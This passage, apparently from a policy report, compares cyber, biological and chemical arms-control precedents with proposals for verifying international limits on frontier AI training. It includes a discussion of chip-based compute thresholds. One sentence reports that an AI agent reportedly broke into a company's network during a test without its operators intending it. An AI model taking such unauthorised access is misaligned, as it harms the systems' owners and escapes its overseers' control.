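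Counts of intrusions are weak evidence of whether a pledge like this one was kept. A security company counts only the break-ins it detects, mostly on its clients' networks. Chinese hacking was also moving from the army towards the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful, so part of the fall could reflect better concealment. A count gives the same weight to the theft of a jet engine's design as to an intrusion that finds nothing. It also cannot show the purpose of an intrusion, which the pledge was about. A spy who copies the plans of a computer chip might pass them to the army, to a company or to both.

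The two governments disagreed on that last point from the start. Both accepted that a state may spy on a company for national security. According to RUSI, China also counted building up its technology base as national security, so it could regard the theft of purely commercial technology as permitted.

A similar promise not to steal AI models would run into this problem. The weights of a frontier model are a company's main commercial asset, and a defence ministry can use them too, so either government could say it had taken them for national security. A promise not to steal weights whatever the motive would avoid that dispute, but both intelligence services would have to give up a target they badly want.

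### Binding duties to police private actors

States have been far more willing to sign treaties about criminals. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention since 2001, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe. Its parties must outlaw hacking, give their police powers to preserve and collect electronic data, and help one another obtain evidence. The duty to help applies to any crime with electronic evidence. If someone used a chatbot to plan a poisoning, police in one member country could already ask another member country to obtain the chatbot company's records.

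The convention does little to restrain governments themselves, which can join it and prosecute hackers while their intelligence services continue their own operations. Its offences cover only access "without right", which, according to the official explanatory report, excludes what a government does under lawful authority, including to protect national security. A party can also refuse to help with an investigation if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

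Russia never joined the Budapest Convention. It objected particularly to Article 32, which lets investigators obtain data stored in another member country without asking that country's government, if someone entitled to disclose the data consents. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. About 70 states, not including the United States, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

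The main objection to the UN convention concerns human rights. Governments must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the convention defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country writes its own criminal law, and some punish same-sex relationships or criticism of the government that severely. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that police will use the treaty to pursue dissidents abroad. Security researchers also worry because the convention allows states to protect people who probe systems in good faith but does not require it.

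The convention has a clause that rules out any interpretation allowing the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to delete the clause during the negotiations and lost the vote by a wide margin. A state may also refuse a request for help if it believes the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Both protections depend on the state that receives the request, so two governments that dislike dissidents could help each other without breaking the convention.

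UN Security Council Resolution 1540 bears more directly on the biological risks from AI. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology. It binds every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. States must not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass laws that prohibit those actors from making, possessing or using such weapons, and prohibit anyone from helping them do so. They must also secure sensitive materials and control their export.

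UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so it did not affect the nuclear arsenals of the Council's five permanent members, each of which could have vetoed it. Some governments objected that the Council's 15 members were making law for everyone else. Most states complied at least formally, and more than 180 have sent the Council's committee a report on their laws. The resolution created no inspectors, so a report shows that a country has a law but much less about whether anyone enforces it.

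States' readiness to accept such duties fits Coe and Vaynman's argument about secrecy. A government can prove that it has passed a law by publishing it, and another government can see whether it answers requests for evidence, without either learning much about the other's defences. Most governments also give up little by accepting these duties, because they already want to catch hackers and terrorists and they gain when their neighbours do the same. A state that limits its own weapons gives up something valuable and often has to accept inspectors to make the limit credible.

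Criminal-law cooperation fails where a government uses or tolerates the criminals, because a treaty on police cooperation has little effect if the police have orders to leave a group alone. At the July 2026 meeting of the Global Mechanism, states said that it was increasingly hard to distinguish between state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers, and that governments were using proxies so that they could deny involvement.

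Criminal law is also poorly suited to accidents. The Budapest Convention's offences require intent. If an AI agent broke into a company's network during a test without its operators intending it, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's agent and Hugging Face, a prosecutor would probably struggle to charge anyone under those offences. States could make it a crime to run such tests carelessly, but that would be closer to safety regulation, and governments would have to decide whether to apply it to their own laboratories.

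### Whether AI will follow the path of cyber operations

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House legal adviser, thinks the cyber record is the best guide to how governments will treat AI in national security. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) rejects the more popular comparison with nuclear weapons. AI seems a less tangible threat and, "for now, less existential", Deeks writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Hurdles to International Regulation of AI Tools*. The leading AI states do not see themselves as equals, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union roughly did, and they keep their AI tools secret. In an interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks added that governments built nuclear weapons, which are hard to make, easy to count and mostly without civilian uses.

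AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also rejects the nuclear comparison, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the comparison raises false hopes of controlling its spread.

From the history of hostile cyber operations, Deeks drew five predictions about autonomous weapons. Most have held up well so far.

| Deeks's prediction in 2023 | The record by December 2026 |
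|---|---|
| No binding global agreement with new rules unless there is a major crisis | None. States have agreed to draft rules but not on whether they will bind |
| Basic agreement that existing international law applies, with disputes about how | Broadly right |
| Close allies set limits on some uses among themselves | Partly right, though allies do much of this work in private |
| The United States, China and Russia might agree on very narrow areas, such as nuclear command | The United States and China did in 2024, without Russia |
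| Governments do most of the work alone, through policy statements and indictments | Right about policy statements. Indictments remain mainly a tool against hackers |

The Council of Europe's AI convention is also consistent with the argument. It is binding, but the governments that wrote it left national security out.

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that AI is less frightening than nuclear weapons. In 2023 Deeks applied it only to the present. In the 2025 interview Deeks also acknowledged having written a book on the subject assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, was not imminent. RUSI's history of the cyber talks suggests that the level of fear matters a great deal. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into decades of negotiation, while cyberattacks have never threatened a country's existence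 and have produced no comparable effort. If governments came to see loss of control of AI as a threat to their countries' existence, the cyber record would be a poor guide to what they would do.

Deeks was also writing about AI that armies and intelligence services use. A limit on how companies train frontier models would affect those services, but it would apply first to private firms. The cyber record is less discouraging for limits of that kind, since it includes two binding conventions on what private people may do.

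People who want binding limits on military AI reply that they need not wait for the major powers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for new rules for AI-powered weapons, which can misjudge unfamiliar situations or behave unpredictably, because existing treaties do not distinguish them from older automated weapons. Wan and colleagues propose a process for getting such rules, modelled on the one that banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs.

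In 2007 a group of states gave up on negotiating limits on cluster munitions in the UN's conventional weapons talks, where any member could block a decision, and started separate talks. They agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and let campaign groups take part. The resulting Convention on Cluster Munitions has 111 members by Wan and colleagues' count. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, but Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty still made these weapons more damaging to a country's reputation.

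That effect has limits. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, because it felt threatened by Russia. The model also suits some AI risks better than others. Many countries can refuse to buy autonomous weapons, so a treaty among them would restrain real buyers, but a treaty on frontier training that left out the United States and China would cover very few of the developers that matter.

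Wan and colleagues' own data partly support Deeks. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think that such agreements are possible only when rivals feel highly vulnerable and trust each other somewhat, a condition similar to the crisis that Deeks considers necessary. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes a position between the two. It accepts that it may be too early for AI arms control, and favours starting with confidence-building measures while researchers develop ways to verify stronger commitments.

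### The AI instruments of 2026

In November 2026 governments produced three AI instruments that can be compared with the cyber ones. None creates a binding duty yet.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

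France had used the same format for cybersecurity in 2018, and more than 80 states eventually supported that earlier Paris Call, including the United States in 2021. So the short list of signatories in 2026 may grow. The more serious weakness is the phrase "where appropriate", which lets each company decide when to test. The Call's one advantage over the UN's cyber norms is that the companies building the technology signed it.

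The second instrument came from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much further, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of no "major military operation" starting without a human. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second could allow machines to make every decision after a general orders an offensive.

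The United States and China agreed on the wording of their one-sentence 2015 pledge, so the United States could later point to what China had broken. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that in Shenzhen neither side explained how the agreement would work. Even with an agreed text, an outsider could hardly tell whether a person had approved a strike or only watched a screen while software carried it out.

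The promise also required little of either government. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the promise and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That week Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Two months earlier the presidents had agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's account of those September talks also mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The cyber record gives more reason to expect a binding agreement on misuse than on any other subject.

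On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that states did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The American government has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. Deeks considers this position reasonable because AI might eventually follow those laws better than tired or grieving soldiers do.

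| Instrument of November 2026 | Legal force | Whose conduct it concerns | Closest cyber precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Political commitment | AI companies and six governments | The 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity |
| Trump–Xi agreement | Political commitment | The American and Chinese armed forces | The 2015 pledge on commercial theft |
| Geneva decision | Undecided | Armed forces that use autonomous weapons | The UN expert groups on cyber norms |

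The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place in the forum that states seeking a cluster munitions ban left in 2007, and it still works by consensus. The cyber experts, who met in separate UN groups, also needed consensus and reached it only on wording that the major powers could read in their own way. The Geneva experts will also be tempted to settle for such wording. A vague text that bound everyone might achieve less than a precise political commitment on, for example, how long an autonomous weapon may operate before a person has to renew its orders.

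None of the three instruments requires states to control private actors, although states have repeatedly accepted such duties. The Security Council could add to Resolution 1540 by requiring every state to make developers protect any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. The resolution may already cover part of this, because its export controls extend to technology on a country's own control list. A government that listed models built to design pathogens would arguably have to control their transfer. The addition would not restrict the armed forces of the five permanent members, so they could support it for the same reason they supported the resolution in 2004.

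An agreement on loss of control over AI would have to restrain the signatory governments themselves, because a government's own laboratory could cause such an accident. Each government would want evidence from inside the others' laboratories.

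## Designing inspections: the experience of the biological weapons talks

Governments spent the 1990s trying to work out how to get such evidence from biological laboratories. They studied the methods, ran trials at real sites and drafted a treaty text of about 200 pages, which the United States rejected in July 2001. Their work is a close precedent for inspecting AI, because a laboratory, like a data centre, can use the same equipment for lawful and banned work.

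### Why the 1972 convention has no inspectors

In July 1969 the British disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, told negotiators in Geneva that verification was "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare". *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) gives his two reasons. The microbes an army might use are generally the same ones medical researchers need, and enough of them to matter in a war could be made secretly in a building the size of a small house or large garage.

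Britain's draft provided for investigations if a country said it had been attacked with biological weapons, but negotiators weakened that provision. The final text left each member responsible for verifying its own compliance. France stayed out until 1984, partly for this reason. In 1980 Sweden led an attempt to add a permanent consultative committee, but members agreed only that any of them could ask for a meeting of experts.

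By 1991 the Cold War was ending, which made inspections easier to discuss, and growing evidence of secret Soviet and Iraqi programmes made them seem more necessary. The members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to find out whether verification was technically possible.

### What the experts found in 1992 and 1993

VEREX met four times under a Hungarian diplomat, Tibor Tóth, and examined 21 possible measures. Twelve of them, such as reading scientific publications, collecting trade data and taking satellite pictures, would work from outside a site. The other nine, such as interviewing staff and checking records, would take place inside it.

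The experts judged each measure by six criteria. Three concerned its effectiveness: how much useful information it would provide, whether it could tell banned work from permitted work, and whether it could settle doubts about compliance. The other three concerned its burden: the staff and equipment it would need, its costs and legal problems, and its effects on research, industry and trade secrets. VEREX's *Report* (1993) gives a verdict on every measure, including these:

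| Measure | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations by the state | A baseline to compare with other evidence | No state is likely to declare banned work |
| Satellite images | Wide coverage | Microbiology has few signs visible from outside |
| Interviews with staff | A great deal of information | Staff may lie |
| Identifying key equipment | An estimate of what the site could produce | Nearly all of it has lawful uses, and staff can move portable items |
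| Samples taken on site | The identity of an agent | A negative result does not rule out a violation |
| Medical examination of staff | Signs of exposure to an agent | An epidemic or mass vaccination can hide them |
| Permanent monitoring instruments | A continuous record of a process | They cannot show what the process is for |

VEREX concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned from permitted work, but that some combinations could do better. It looked at five examples, one of which combined declarations, information sharing between states, satellite images and visual inspection. The experts were looking for combinations in which the measures made each other more effective. A declaration, for instance, gives an inspector something to check the plant against. If a plant has declared two fermenters and the inspector counts three, the third needs explaining, even though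 it is ordinary equipment.

Combining inspection measures can make a hidden programme easier to detect, but it can also increase false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks has a 30% chance of exposing a hidden programme. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three rely on the same forged records, the chance may stay close to 30%. If each check wrongly raises suspicion at 5% of honest sites, three independent checks will do so at about 14% of them. VEREX also warned that some combinations would make the weaknesses of individual measures worse.

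UN inspectors in Iraq soon succeeded with this approach. Suppliers' records showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed only a small fraction of that, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Inspectors had already visited Iraq's main biological weapons factory, which the government had presented as an animal-feed plant. After inspectors confronted it with the trade data, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, a month before the defection of Saddam's son-in-law revealed much more. Getting this admission took four years, even though the inspectors had sweeping powers that Iraq had accepted only after losing a war.

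VEREX said in its final report that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention, but did not say that they would make the convention verifiable. Governments that wanted a protocol and those that doubted one could both cite the report.

### The draft protocol

In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement. The group, also led by Tóth, negotiated from 1995 to 2001. According to Feakes, the last full version of its working text had 23 articles and 1,100 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. In April 2001 Tóth replaced that text with a "composite text" containing his best guesses at compromises.

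The composite text had three main parts:

- **Declarations.** Each state would report every year on six kinds of activity, including biological defence programmes and vaccine production.
- **Visits.** Inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random, to check that the declarations were accurate. States could also ask for visits to get technical help, and there was a procedure for clearing up doubts about a declaration.
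- **Investigations.** If one state accused another of a violation, inspectors could investigate a suspicious outbreak or a particular facility, including one that the state had not declared.

A new organisation modelled on the OPCW would carry out the visits and inspections. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, reports that negotiators expected it to need about 250 people and $30 million a year (about $53 million in 2023 prices) to conduct some 100 visits and inspections annually.

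Much of the argument was about random visits. Britain and several other European countries thought that declarations would mean little if nobody checked them. The American drug industry opposed routine visits, and the US government shared many of its doubts. In the composite text, random visits had become quite limited. Up to four inspectors would come for two days, after two weeks' notice, and they would have no right to take samples. The host would decide how much they saw.

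States also disagreed about the votes needed to start or stop an investigation. The United States wanted a majority of the new organisation's council to approve an investigation of a facility before it could start. Others wanted the investigation to go ahead unless a majority voted to stop it. Under the American rule, an accused state could keep inspectors out if enough council members sided with it or abstained.

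Russia wanted agreed lists of agents and quantities. Many Western governments feared that states would then treat anything missing from the lists as legal, which would undermine the purpose rule in Article I. Iran and other developing countries wanted easier access to biotechnology in return for accepting inspections.

### Trials at real sites

Some governments ran trial visits while diplomats were still arguing about whether visits would expose secrets. The Netherlands and Canada held a joint trial at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pilot plant for making drugs. They reported to VEREX in 1993 that the access had not compromised commercial confidentiality.

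Later trials tested parts of the proposed protocol. Britain and Brazil ran a joint practice visit in 1996 that involved no accusation. Britain's *Use of a simulated declaration format in a practice visit* (1997) describes a trial in which the visitors worked from a mock declaration, and Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999) describes a trial at a vaccine plant. These bring the total to at least five trials by 1999, and other governments held more.

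Companies had good reasons to worry about visiting inspectors. A drug maker's secrets can include its strain of microbe, the nutrients and temperatures that make the strain productive, and the steps for purifying the product. Live biological samples are especially sensitive because they may contain the valuable organism itself, which a competitor could grow, whereas a chemical sample shows what a company makes. VEREX suggested analysing samples with the site's own equipment to reduce this risk.

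The trials are better evidence about protecting secrets than about detecting cheating. The hosts were cooperative and had no weapons programme to hide, so a smooth visit could not show whether inspectors would have found one. Governments also chose the sites and reported on their own trials. In a more demanding test, one team would have disguised forbidden work at a site, using a harmless substitute, and another team would have tried to find it.

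The United States had particular reason to run such tests, because a 1999 law required its government to assess on-site inspections through experiments. CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) reports that the government had still not done so five years later. CSIS, a Washington think tank, had brought together 14 experts from the American drug and biotechnology industries, at least two of whom had inspected suspected weapons sites in Iraq. They planned a trial inspection lasting five days:

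1. Inspectors tour the site, examine its collection of microbe strains and take a sample of the final product.
2. They read records that refer to one another, so that a forger would have to change many documents consistently.
3. They interview managers, and staff on the production line and in the laboratories.
4. They compare the results and ask whether the site makes scientific and financial sense.

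Under the experts' plan, companies could black out confidential details unrelated to compliance. The experts expected documents and samples to be the most revealing evidence. The plan was still untested, but the experts had spent their careers in the industry that inspections supposedly threatened.

### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the composite text, even with changes. He gave three main reasons and also raised a concern about export controls.

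Mahley argued first that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. Such a country could do the banned work at an undeclared site, or clean up a declared site in the two weeks before a visit.

Supporters replied that they had never expected certainty, but that a cheating state would have to keep its declarations, records and staff consistent for years, knowing that an investigation might follow. They also pointed out that American negotiators had pushed for milder visits. Mahley was probably right that four people with two days and no samples would rarely catch anyone. But that supports having a stronger protocol as much as having none, and the CSIS experts wanted a stronger one, with five days and a sample.

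Mahley's second reason was the risk to biological defence. A list of the agents a country's defence laboratories study and the vaccines they are developing could show an enemy which diseases the country cannot yet treat. Supporters answered that hosts would control access during visits and that members already reported on their defence programmes in the voluntary annual exchange.

Six weeks later The New York Times disclosed the three secret American defence projects, which the United States had left out of that exchange. A binding duty to declare such work might have forced the United States to choose between revealing the projects and breaking the protocol. The American worry was therefore genuine, but projects like these were also why other countries wanted declarations.

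Some governments have since shown that a defence laboratory can admit foreign visitors. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) describes a 2015 exercise in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another's work and visited five facilities. In 2016 Germany invited other members to its main military medical laboratory to judge its compliance, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Increasing transparency in biodefence*. These hosts invited their guests and chose what to show them, which is much easier than admitting inspectors at a rival's request.

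The third reason was that the protocol would put "confidential business information at risk". Supporters could point to the trials, and to drug companies' existing practice of admitting inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who see far more than a two-day visitor would. The FDA comparison is useful but incomplete, because the agency answers to American courts and companies need its approval to sell medicines. An international team might include someone from a competitor's country, and the company would gain nothing from the visit.

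The talks ended without an agreed final report. In December 2001 the United States proposed closing down the Ad Hoc Group, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. The United States was not solely responsible for the failure. Feakes notes that some other states had also opposed using the composite text as the basis for negotiation and that many wanted changes. Because of the American decision, they never had to say whether they would have accepted the text.

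### How chemical inspections differ

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, shows that states can accept intrusive inspections of a dual-use industry. Members declare their chemical weapons and the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors routinely visit those sites, whether or not anyone suspects the host of a violation.

A member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The request goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can use managed access, under which it may:

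- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays;
- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether particular banned or controlled chemicals are present;
- let inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter instead of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to a sensitive area.

A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, if inspectors want to enter a locked room that contains a secret radar, the host could show them that the room has no pipes, ventilation or chemical storage.

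An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets rules for keeping what inspectors learn confidential. The OPCW may collect only the information it needs, and it classifies confidential material by sensitivity. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a commission handles disputes about leaks. An inspector may still remember something useful, but the rules give companies someone to hold responsible.

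No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Perhaps the threat of one deters cheating, but states may also be reluctant to ask. A request is a public accusation and may reveal the accuser's intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and appear to clear the accused. Governments have preferred quieter consultations and, in Syria, special fact-finding missions. After Syria joined in 2013, inspectors had regular access but still could not be sure that it had declared its whole chemical programme.

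Chemicals are also easier to check than microbes. An inspector can add a plant's production and purchases to its opening stock, subtract what it used, sold and lost, and compare the result with what is in the tanks. This method, called material accounting, works because chemicals do not reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies about a millionfold in ten hours, so a missing gram can matter as much as a missing tonne. Such fast growth also means that a state can destroy its stock before an inspection and grow another one afterwards.

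Revill therefore concludes that material accounting does not carry over to biological weapons. Members of the convention made a similar point in a 2023 debate, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP 2023). They suggested learning instead from the monitoring of nuclear tests, which combines technically very different kinds of data.

Biological sites can also be small. Revill cites a count of 69 maximum-containment laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating and the rest were planned or under construction. About half occupy less space than a tennis court. By contrast, making enough nerve agent for a war usually takes a much larger plant and tonnes of ingredients that inspectors can trace.

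American chemical companies also took part in trial inspections while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and helped develop its procedures. The biotechnology industry never developed the same stake in the outcome of the biological weapons talks.

### Verification returns to the agenda

The BWC's members did not formally discuss verification again for about 20 years, until a working group they created in 2022 put it back on the agenda. In December 2023, *The Ad Hoc Group in hindsight* (Littlewood 2023) advised the working group to treat the old protocol as a point of reference rather than a starting point, and warned against assuming that the only choice was between legally binding verification and everything else.

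By August 2025 the delegations largely agreed that a system would begin with states collecting data and declaring it to an international body for evaluation. They disagreed about what should happen next. CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025) reports that some had concerns about using publicly available information, while others suggested new practice visits.

Many delegations supported setting up another working group that would meet for 20 days a year to study verification. Its meetings would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30% of the convention's budget. Under the draft mandate, the group would examine "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures", according to CBW Events (2025).

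On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a change for the United States, which had rejected the protocol in 2001 and resisted talks on verification for years afterwards. But Trump did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

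When the working group's ninth session opened nearly eleven months later, states had submitted only one working paper for it, from Iran, on attacks on peaceful biological facilities. CBW Events records that during the session the United States questioned the verification text's reference to legally binding measures. It is consistent to want an AI system without a binding treaty, but without binding duties the system would have to work with whatever data states chose to provide.

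A small group led by the Netherlands eventually found a compromise by borrowing words from Article I. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on almost all the sub-paragraphs on what the verification talks might cover, and on 93.5% of the whole draft report, at least informally. Any state could still reopen a paragraph if the full report failed. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

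The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Even if it succeeded completely, the only result would be a new group to study the question that VEREX first took up in 1992.

### What AI could add to biological monitoring

AI could make some of VEREX's 21 measures much cheaper. The experts worried that monitoring publications and laws would produce too much material and that translation would be expensive. Language models can now read papers, patents, tenders and job advertisements in many languages and compare them with a state's declarations. This comparison would flag a laboratory that declared only veterinary vaccines but kept hiring specialists in human diseases caught by inhalation.

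AI may also help to trace engineered microbes to the laboratories that made them. In 2020 a team led by Ethan Alley trained a neural network on pieces of engineered DNA from a public collection. Given a new piece, the network picked the right laboratory out of more than 1,300 about 70% of the time. But all those laboratories had openly shared their work. A secret programme would provide no examples to learn from, and it could imitate another laboratory's style.

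False alarms would be a serious problem for any system that searched for rare violations. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant sites, of which five do banned work, and an AI system flags 80% of those five and 2% of the rest. It would correctly flag four sites and wrongly flag about 200, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong. Inspectors would need about two years to check them all at the 100 visits a year that the protocol's negotiators had in mind. The system would still be useful for deciding where to send inspectors first, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for accusing a government.

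A system "that everyone can trust" would also be difficult to build. Russia or China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on the output of an American model whose training data they could not examine. If they could examine the model in detail, they might learn how to avoid being flagged. Revill argues that states have to validate any new technology and agree on the procedures for using it, and in the 1990s they found it harder to agree on procedures than on techniques.

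AI might help more with protecting companies' secrets than with detecting violations. A model running on a computer at the site could read a company's full production records and report only whether they were consistent, so inspectors would not have to see the recipe. Inspectors would need to know that the records were genuine, and the company would need to know that the computer sent nothing else out. Both problems are old, but they are more worth solving now that a model can read thousands of pages in an afternoon.

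### Lessons for AI inspections

Drafters of AI inspections can learn most from how the protocol talks failed. Each compromise made the visits less intrusive but also less likely to find anything. By 2001 opponents could say both that the protocol threatened secrets and that it would not catch cheats. Drafters should therefore decide early what inspections must detect, and how quickly, and refuse compromises that would make them fall short of that standard. If the two sides cannot agree on inspections that meet it, a modest confidence-building measure would be more honest than inspections that do not.

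The trials suggest a second improvement, which is to test whether inspectors can find a planted violation. This is easier for AI than for biology. A realistic test of biological inspectors needs physical equipment and a harmless substitute for a germ, like those in the Pentagon's Nevada factory. To test AI inspectors, a company could hide a mock forbidden training run among ordinary jobs in its own data centre and challenge a team to find it. Repeated tests would show negotiators how often inspectors find the hidden run and which secrets they see along the way. The biological negotiators argued about both questions for years because they never had this evidence.

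Routine visits also deserve more effort than dramatic inspection powers that states may never use. The OPCW's routine inspections have given chemical companies and governments decades of practice, while its challenge inspections remain untested. In a crisis over AI, a government would probably be even more reluctant to demand entry to a rival's military data centre.

How far the physical lessons carry over depends on which part of AI an agreement covers:

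| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a small hidden stock multiply? | No | Yes, within hours or days | Model weights can, by copying. Chips cannot |
| How large is the equipment? | Usually a substantial plant | Possibly one small building | Thousands of chips to train a frontier model, far fewer to run one |
| What can a sample show? | Whether a banned chemical is present | Which organism is present, but often not its purpose | What a model can do, if the host lets inspectors test it |

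Inspectors can count chips, as they can chemicals, and ask where the missing ones went. Weights are more like microbes, because one stolen or hidden copy is enough to make any number of others. An agreement that limits large training runs could therefore borrow a good deal from chemical inspections. But an agreement that tries to ensure that no forbidden model exists anywhere would face Mulley's problem again, since a model could be hidden on a storage drive rather than in a garage.

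Managed access would be harder to apply to data centres. At a chemical site, a host can put a sheet over a secret machine and still let inspectors see that the room contains no chemical reactor. In a data centre, permitted and forbidden work may run on identical machines and differ only in the data and code, which the host most wants to hide. Inspectors would need a way to tell whether a computation is permitted without seeing its contents.

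## Checking what is done with AI chips and data centres

A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, whatever data and code the developer uses. If inspectors know how many chips a state has and can account for nearly all the work those chips did, they can therefore rule out a banned run without reading anyone's code. Both conditions are hard to meet, and some of the tools needed to meet them do not exist yet.

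### How many chips a banned run needs

A chip-day is the work one chip does in 24 hours. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes 29 days on 1,000 chips.

Newer chips need far less time. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a top speed of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that a developer gets half that speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 510,000 chip-days, or 17 days on 30,000 chips. Part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers, so an agreement would have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

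The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2 kilowatts for each B200, including servers and cooling.

| Operations | H100s and time | B200s for the same time | Power | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 30,000 for 96 days | 5,400 | 42 or 11 megawatts | A large building, a substation, cooling equipment, big chip orders |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 for 29 days | 1,800 | 14 or 3.6 megawatts | The same signs, but fainter |
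| 10²⁴ | 1,000 for 29 days | 180 | 1.4 or 0.4 megawatts | Very little, since the chips fit in part of an ordinary data centre |
| 10²² | 16 for 18 days | 3 | 22 or 6 kilowatts | Nothing |

A limit of 10²⁶ is therefore much easier to verify from outside than one of 10²⁴. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model, so states may have to lower the limit until it covers training runs that outsiders can't detect.

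### What inspectors have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that a state would have to support:

- its declared work happened as described;
- the declared models, data and code obey the rules;
- its known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- it has no hidden data centres or scattered groups of chips that could break the rules.

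They propose six layers of evidence. One comes from security features built into AI chips. Two come from devices outside the chips, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure physical signals such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance largely on its own, so a state that defeated one would still face the others.

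*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. The six layers roughly fit these categories. Inspectors and whistleblowers provide oversight, mathematical checks on records provide proof, and chips and sensors are infrastructure. The paper's twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers, which is some evidence that specialists on both sides can agree on a vocabulary, though the paper does not commit either government to anything.

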